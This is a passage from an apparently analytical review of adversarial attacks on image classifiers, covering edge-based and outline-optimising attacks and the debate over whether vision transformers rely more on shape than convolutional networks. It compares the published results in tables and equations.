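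Another result fits the contour explanation better. When a defence transformed each image before Inception-v3 classified it, FineFool succeeded on 58.6% of images, compared with 32.9% for Carlini–Wagner and 29.0% for a momentum attack. With blurring instead, all three attacks succeeded on between 52% and 55% of images. Chen and colleagues argue that the transformation preserves contours, and the perturbation with them, while blurring destroys both, but they did not test this separately.

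A perturbation can concentrate on edges without erasing them. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) illustrates this with a panda photograph attacked in four ways to fool ResNet-152. When the perturbations were small, the photograph's Canny edge map stayed almost intact. This single example shows that a network can fail while the edges remain easy to detect.

Other attacks exaggerate the detail in a photograph. In *EdgeFool*, Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2019) trained a small network to enhance details and cause misclassification at the same time. They tested the attack on ResNet-50, ResNet-18 and AlexNet. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) extended the method to other common image filters, such as brightness corrections, but the extended method was tested on the same three convolutional classifiers.

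### Attacks computed on an edge detector

In *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, Cosgrove and Yuille attacked HED, an edge-detection network that gives each pixel a probability of lying on an edge. HED was trained on photographs in which people had marked the boundaries. They ran ten steps of a momentum attack with a budget of 16 grey levels, then gave the altered images to ordinary classifiers. The attack used no information about these classifiers.

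One version of the attack tried to suppress edges by lowering HED's edge probability everywhere, and another tried to create edges by raising it. The table gives the classifiers' ImageNet accuracy under both versions, under the edge-creating perturbations with their pixels shuffled, and under ordinary perturbations computed on VGG16.

| Classifier | Clean | Edges suppressed | Edges created | Created, then shuffled | Attack on VGG16 |
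|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.3% | 26.6% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 36.5% | 30.3% | 64.3% | 64.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 72.8% | 43.4% | 36.4% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 45.5% | 37.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.1% | 49.7% | 42.3% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 53.1% | 45.9% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Randomly resizing the image during the attack made the edge-creating version slightly stronger, lowering accuracy to 14.3% for VGG16 and 35.0% for ResNet-50. VGG16 was probably the most vulnerable because HED has the same architecture and started from VGG16's weights. The ResNets have a different design, so their accuracy losses of 32 to 41 points are more informative.

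The shuffled perturbations did little damage even though they contained the same changes to pixel values, so the spatial structure of the perturbation matters. But shuffling removes all structure, including texture, so it does not isolate the effect of edges. The more damaging version was designed to create edges everywhere, even on plain surfaces, rather than target the photograph's existing contours. The suppression attack comes closer to targeting those contours. It did less damage, perhaps partly because it often failed to remove clear, high-contrast edges.

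Perturbations computed on VGG16 barely affected the ResNets, which Cosgrove and Yuille take as a sign that attacks on edges transfer unusually well. But their baseline may have been weak, since Ma and colleagues' momentum attack on Inception-v4 fooled other convolutional networks on 48.9% of images with the same budget. The edge detector HED may also be a good source model because its internal features come from a classifier, and an attack that disrupts them may damage more than edge detection. Cosgrove and Yuille leave the reason for the transfer open.

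They also tested how training affects this weakness, using a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylised images to make it rely more on shape. It did better when the attack created edges with random resizing (48.8% against 35.0%) or suppressed them (51.8% against 45.5%). It did worse under a third version, which was designed only to make HED's edge map wrong (41.0% against 46.2%). The same architecture's vulnerability to an edge attack can therefore depend on its training images and on what the attack does to the edges.

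### Optimising a whole outline

Unlike the other edge-based studies, *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (Wang, Yong and colleagues, 2025) tested both convolutional and self-attention classifiers. For this experiment, the researchers drew a bright silhouette on a black background rather than altering photographs, and adjusted its outline until a network assigned it to a chosen class.

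Each outline is a sum of rotating terms:

$$F(t) = \sum_{k=-K}^{K} c_k\,e^{ikt}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 2\pi.$$

As $t$ increases, $F(t)$ traces a closed curve, with its real part giving the horizontal position and its imaginary part the vertical one. The term $c_0$ places the shape in the image. Adding only $c_1$ produces a circle, and further terms add bumps and corners. With $K = 25$, the attack has 51 complex numbers to adjust. The method fills in the shape by calculating how many times the curve winds around each pixel, which is once for a pixel inside a simple curve and zero times for one outside. This calculation is smooth enough for gradients to pass from the classifier back to the outline.

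Wang and colleagues made silhouettes for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They tested five convolutional networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121, VGG16 and MobileNetV2) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-B). With $K$ above 20, success rates exceeded 96% for most of the networks and were about 90% for Swin-B. A silhouette without surface texture can thus make either kind of model predict almost any class. Swin-B's rate may be lower because it is less sensitive to outlines, or only because the optimisation worked less well on it.

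The outlines do not always resemble the object. The silhouette for a tench looked like a fish. The one for a golden retriever was more abstract, but ResNet-50 still gave it a confidence of 81.5%. Complex outlines can include fine detail that works somewhat like texture. For the class "ice bear", raising $K$ from 5 to 25 increased the confidence from 1.1% to 98.9%.

Wang and colleagues also used outlines in attacks on real photographs, but only against object detectors. They placed a plain white shape over a person and optimised its outline so that the detector would miss the person. In one example, rectangles, ellipses, triangles and stars of similar area left the detector's confidence above 93%, while the optimised shape lowered it to 15.9%. The colour and area were almost the same, so the difference must come mainly from the outline and which parts of the person it covered. The attack also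 worked on two other detectors. All three normally use convolutional networks to process the image, so these results are further evidence that a contour can mislead such networks.

### Differences in budget and method

The success rates of these attacks cannot be used to rank the networks, because the attacks change the image by different amounts and use different information.

| Attack | Size of the change | Use of the target's gradients | Self-attention classifiers tested |
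|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel filter | About 25 levels for a typical value | None | None |
| Learned filter | About 25 levels for a typical value | To train the filter | None |
| FineFool | At most about 2.7 levels | For every image | None |
| Attack on HED | At most 16 levels | None | None |
| Fourier silhouettes | No limit, no original photograph | For every silhouette | ViT-B/16, Swin-B |

The attack on HED lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 38 points without random resizing, while the learned 3×3 filter changed the network's prediction on 51% of images. The HED attack could change each pixel value by at most 16 levels, which keeps the PSNR at 24 decibels or higher, so the filter's changes, at 20 decibels, were larger overall than any the HED attack could make. The two studies also used different images and counted success differently.

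Edge changes can therefore fool convolutional networks too. If Veerabadran and colleagues' finding about contours holds, the two ensembles differ in degree, which they measured as edge strength, and the weakness is not unique to self-attention. The studies that attacked photographs did not measure this difference, because none of them applied the same edge perturbations to both kinds of classifier.

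The Sobel attack would make this comparison easy because it does not depend on the target model. An experimenter could give the same altered photographs to a ViT and a convolutional network, and use noise of equal PSNR as the control.

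## Do self-attention models rely more on shape?

If self-attention models are easier to fool along contours, one explanation is that they recognise objects by shape while convolutional networks recognise them by texture. The higher shape bias of Veerabadran and colleagues' self-attention ensemble (46.9% against 41.7%) fits this explanation, as does ViT-B's apparent reliance on phase. But the evidence for this difference depends heavily on how researchers train and test the models, and a model that uses shape can still be easy to fool.

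### The cue-conflict test

The usual test of shape bias comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018). It uses style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People see a cat, but convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify it as an elephant.

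The test uses 16 everyday classes, such as "cat", "car" and "clock". If a model gives the shape's class on $N_{\text{shape}}$ images and the texture's class on $N_{\text{texture}}$ images, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

A high shape bias does not mean that a model is good at recognising shapes, because the formula ignores every image that the model assigns to neither the shape's class nor the texture's. Suppose one model follows shape on 300 of 1,000 images and texture on 450. Its shape bias is 40%. Another model follows shape on 40 images and texture on 10, so its shape bias is 80%, although it recognises the shape far less often.

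Geirhos and colleagues also found that training data can reverse the bias toward texture. In Stylized-ImageNet, each photograph has the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer helps identify the object. Convolutional networks trained on these images classify mostly by shape.

### Vision transformers on the same test

Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, compared four ViTs with a Big Transfer ResNet-50. All five models had the same pre-training on ImageNet-21k, and the ViTs had a higher shape bias than the ResNet. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, also found a higher shape bias in DeiT-S than in a ResNet-50 of almost equal size, with both trained only on ImageNet. Both papers show these scores in graphs without exact figures.

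The first comparison matches the training data and the second also matches the size, so neither training data nor size seems to explain the ViTs' lead. The training recipes may explain some of it, because DeiT's recipe includes heavy augmentation. When Tuli and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 and their ResNet further on images altered by blur, noise, colour changes and other operations, both models' shape bias rose.

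Naseer and colleagues produced much larger changes by training DeiT on Stylized-ImageNet. They also built versions with an extra "shape token", which learned from a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet. These versions can classify an image using either the class token or the shape token.

| Model | Token that supplies the answer | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T, Stylized-ImageNet | Class | 40.5% | 87% |
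| DeiT-S, Stylized-ImageNet | Class | 52.5% | 93% |
| DeiT-T with shape token | Class | 71.8% | 35% |
| DeiT-T with shape token | Shape | 63.4% | 44% |
| DeiT-S with shape token | Class | 75.3% | 39% |
| DeiT-S with shape token | Shape | 67.7% | 47% |

DeiT-S can have a shape bias of 39% or 93%, depending on its training. Within one trained network, switching from the class token to the shape token raises the shape bias by eight or nine points, which is more than the five-point gap between Veerabadran and colleagues' two ensembles.

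A higher shape bias does not make a model's mistakes more human-like in every respect. Tuli and colleagues found that the ViTs resembled people more than the ResNet did in which classes they got wrong. But the ResNet was closer to people in which wrong class it chose for each true class, a comparison that covers 240 kinds of error. The researchers suggest that the two results differ because the shape bias measure leaves out most wrong answers. Their further training on altered images raised the ResNet's shape bias, but its errors became less like people's.

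### Objections to cue conflict

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test exaggerates the role of texture in convolutional networks. They have three objections to its design:

- The "texture" half of an image often includes colours and pieces of outline from the second object, so a network that follows it may be responding to local shape.
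- The texture fills the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence from all positions therefore receives far more evidence for the texture's class.
- People in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouette of each class, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

An earlier experiment supports the second objection. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, a 2022 paper, replaced the background of each cue-conflict image with white and then faded the original background back in. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to the strength of the background, and it also rose with the size of the object. Doubling an object's width doubles the length of its outline but quadruples the area its texture covers.

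These objections mainly concern the claim that convolutional networks prefer texture. They weaken the comparison with ViTs less, because both kinds of model received the same images. The comparison could still be unfair if convolutional networks add up background evidence in a way that ViTs do not.

Burgert and colleagues also point out that a model's preference between two conflicting cues does not show how much it relies on either one. A model might follow texture when texture and shape disagree, but still recognise most ordinary photographs with the texture removed.

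### Removing one cue at a time

To measure how much models need each cue, Burgert and colleagues weakened one at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained:

- **Global shape:** they cut the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Each piece is about 75 pixels wide, so many parts of objects stay whole.
- **Local shape:** they did the same with a 6×6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
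- **Texture:** they smoothed away fine detail with a bilateral filter.
- **Colour:** they converted the image to shades of grey.

They used 50 images from each of the 16 classes and also tested 20 people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy after each change as a share of accuracy on the original images. A lower figure means the model relied more on the weakened cue.

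| Observer | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
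| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| ViT trained with CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

(CLIP trains a model to match images with their captions.)

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was weakened and almost three quarters when local shape was weakened. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training raised the ResNet's score on images with weakened local shape by 34 points, to within two points of the ViT's. DeiT and Swin did better still, but they have more than three times as many weights as the ResNet.

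By this measure, the ordinary ResNet relies on local shape more than the ViT does. The usual explanation of the contour finding assumes the opposite. The two tests can give different results because they define shape and texture differently. An eye or a piece of a wheel can be part of the "texture" in a cue-conflict image, but Burgert and colleagues count it as local shape.

Their comparison of cues has its own weakness because they weakened shape more than texture. By their own measures, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape, so the stronger change may explain part of the larger loss. The task also matters. When a ResNet-50 had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy with weakened texture and 24% with weakened local shape. Fine texture probably matters more for telling similar dog breeds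 apart than for telling a dog from a car.

Every model received the same changes, so the comparison between models avoids the problem of unequal strength. But shuffling may favour some models for reasons unrelated to shape. It creates artificial edges between the pieces, and Burgert and colleagues note that some augmentation methods resemble shuffling, so modern training may have prepared networks for the test. ViTs also cope unusually well with broken-up images. When Naseer and colleagues blanked out a random half of the patches, DeiT-S still reached 70% accuracy, while ResNet-50 reached only 0.1%. A ViT may therefore score well after shuffling because it can use scattered pieces, whatever they contain.

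Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of images. Those trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than those trained on ordinary photographs, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour. So the same architecture can depend on different cues when the task changes.

### Using a feature and resisting changes to it

Even if self-attention models did rely more on shape, this would not tell us whether they are harder to fool. Suppose a network computes one number $S(x)$ that measures how well the shape fits a class and another number $T(x)$ that measures how well the texture fits, and combines them into a score:

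$$z(x) = a\,S(x) + b\,T(x).$$

A small perturbation $\delta$ changes this score by approximately

$$a\,\nabla S(x)\cdot\delta + b\,\nabla T(x)\cdot\delta.$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ describe how much the network uses each feature. The gradients describe how easily changing the pixels alters the network's measurement of that feature. Cue-conflict and cue-removal tests give information about the weights but don't measure the gradients.

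Suppose an attacker can lower $S$ by 1 and $T$ by 3 within the perturbation budget. A network with $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.7$ loses 0.3 + 2.1 = 2.4 points of score. A network with $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.3$ loses 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6, so relying on shape helps. But if the attacker can change only $S$, the second network loses 0.7 points and the first only 0.3. A shape-reliant network can therefore be more robust overall and still be weaker against attacks on shape. If the attacker could instead lower $S$ by 3 and $T$ by 1, relying on shape would be a disadvantage even when the attacker can change both.

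A small perturbation can disrupt a network's measurement of shape even when a person still sees the same outline. For example, the attacked panda photograph kept nearly all its edges but still fooled ResNet-152.

### Does a higher shape bias go with robustness?

Naseer and colleagues attacked their models with FGSM, five-step PGD and a universal adversarial patch. For both DeiT and ResNet-50, the models trained on Stylized-ImageNet were more vulnerable than those trained on ordinary ImageNet. The more vulnerable models included a DeiT-S with a shape bias of 93%, so a high shape bias is not enough to make a model robust.

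The Stylized-ImageNet versions of DeiT were also trained without augmentation, so the experiment does not show that shape bias causes vulnerability. Results on images with ordinary distortions, such as noise and fog, suggest that the missing augmentation matters. DeiT-S's error score rose from 54.6 to 84.0 with Stylized-ImageNet training, while the score of ResNet-50, which had no augmentation in either case, rose only from 76.7 to 77.3. These results also give little support to Geirhos and colleagues' claim that networks with a higher shape bias cope better with distorted images.

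Adversarial training, in contrast, makes convolutional networks more robust and also shifts them towards shape. This is plausibly because an attacker with a small perturbation budget can change fine texture more easily than a large outline, so the network learns to rely on fine texture less. The shift towards shape would then result from learning to withstand attacks, and increasing a network's shape bias in some other way would not necessarily give the same protection.

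This complicates a broader survey, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, in which Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) asked whether models that resemble human vision are harder to fool. They ran AutoAttack on 118 models with budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 grey level, then compared robust accuracy with the models' scores on 106 tests from Brain-Score, a library that includes comparisons with human behaviour and with recordings from the primate visual cortex.

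Average scores predicted robustness poorly. The average over the brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy, and the average over the behavioural tests explained about 7%. Some individual tests did much better, including several cue-conflict tests: models that followed shape more often tended to be more robust. (The paper's conclusion describes these as tests of a preference for texture, but their scores rise when a model follows shape.)

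Some of the 118 models were adversarially trained, which could produce this correlation by itself. As a hypothetical example, 100 ordinary models might average 30% shape bias and 5% robust accuracy, while 18 adversarially trained models average 60% and 50%. If the standard deviations within each group were 10 points for shape bias and 5 for robust accuracy, the correlation across all 118 models would be about 0.70, even with no correlation within either group. Calculating the correlation separately for each group would show whether shape bias predicts robustness among models with the same type of training.

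Shape bias and robustness could also have a common cause. Hoak and colleagues cite work by Subramanian and colleagues, who linked both to the band of spatial frequencies a network uses to recognise objects.

### A small ViT and the edges that survive

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested whether a ViT's supposed preference for shape helps it to read damaged images. The experiment reverses the usual attack. It makes a large, visible change that hides the object from people while the attacked network keeps its correct answer:

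$$\|x'-x\|_2 \ge \varepsilon_l \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') = y.$$

Each step lowers the loss for the correct class, and a projection keeps the image at least $\varepsilon_l$ away from the original. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 5 means a typical change of about 23 grey levels per pixel value, and a distance of 16 means about 74.

Borji found that these changes destroyed texture sooner than edges. In images made using ResNet-18, a measure of texture similarity fell to zero at a distance of 5, while the overlap between the Canny edge maps before and after the change was still 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. If ViTs rely more on shape, a ViT should use the surviving edges better than a second convolutional network.

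The ViT did worse than one convolutional network on images made on the other. Borji measured each model's accuracy as a share of its accuracy on the original images, and the ViT's share was lower by 0.08 to 0.11 at every distance from 2.5 to 16. Borji concludes that shape bias does not help a model classify these images.

The experiment is small. It used 200 images per source network, and the ViT had only 1.8 million weights and a clean accuracy of 83.2%, compared with 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 90.2% for VGG-11. Borji also did not measure the ViT's shape bias, relying instead on earlier papers about much larger models.

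Almost all of the ViT's disadvantage seems to come from one pair of networks. At a distance of 12, VGG-11 correctly classified 50% of the images made on ResNet-18, and the ViT 25%. On images made on VGG-11, ResNet-18 scored 23% and the ViT 22%, which is no disadvantage after allowing for the ViT's lower clean accuracy. The attack also adds evidence for the correct class in a form that suits the source network. VGG-11 may have responded to some of that evidence in the images made on ResNet-18. If so, its higher score is weak evidence of how well it uses edges.

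The surviving edges may also have held too little information for any model to use. Noise creates new edges, and some overlap with the original ones by chance. If the original edge map marks 20% of positions and an unrelated one marks 30%, the expected overlap score would be 0.24. Borji measured 0.31 at a distance of 16. The accuracy of a classifier trained only on edge maps fell from 60% on the original images to 19% at a distance of 5 and 10.5% at 16, close to the 10% expected from guessing.
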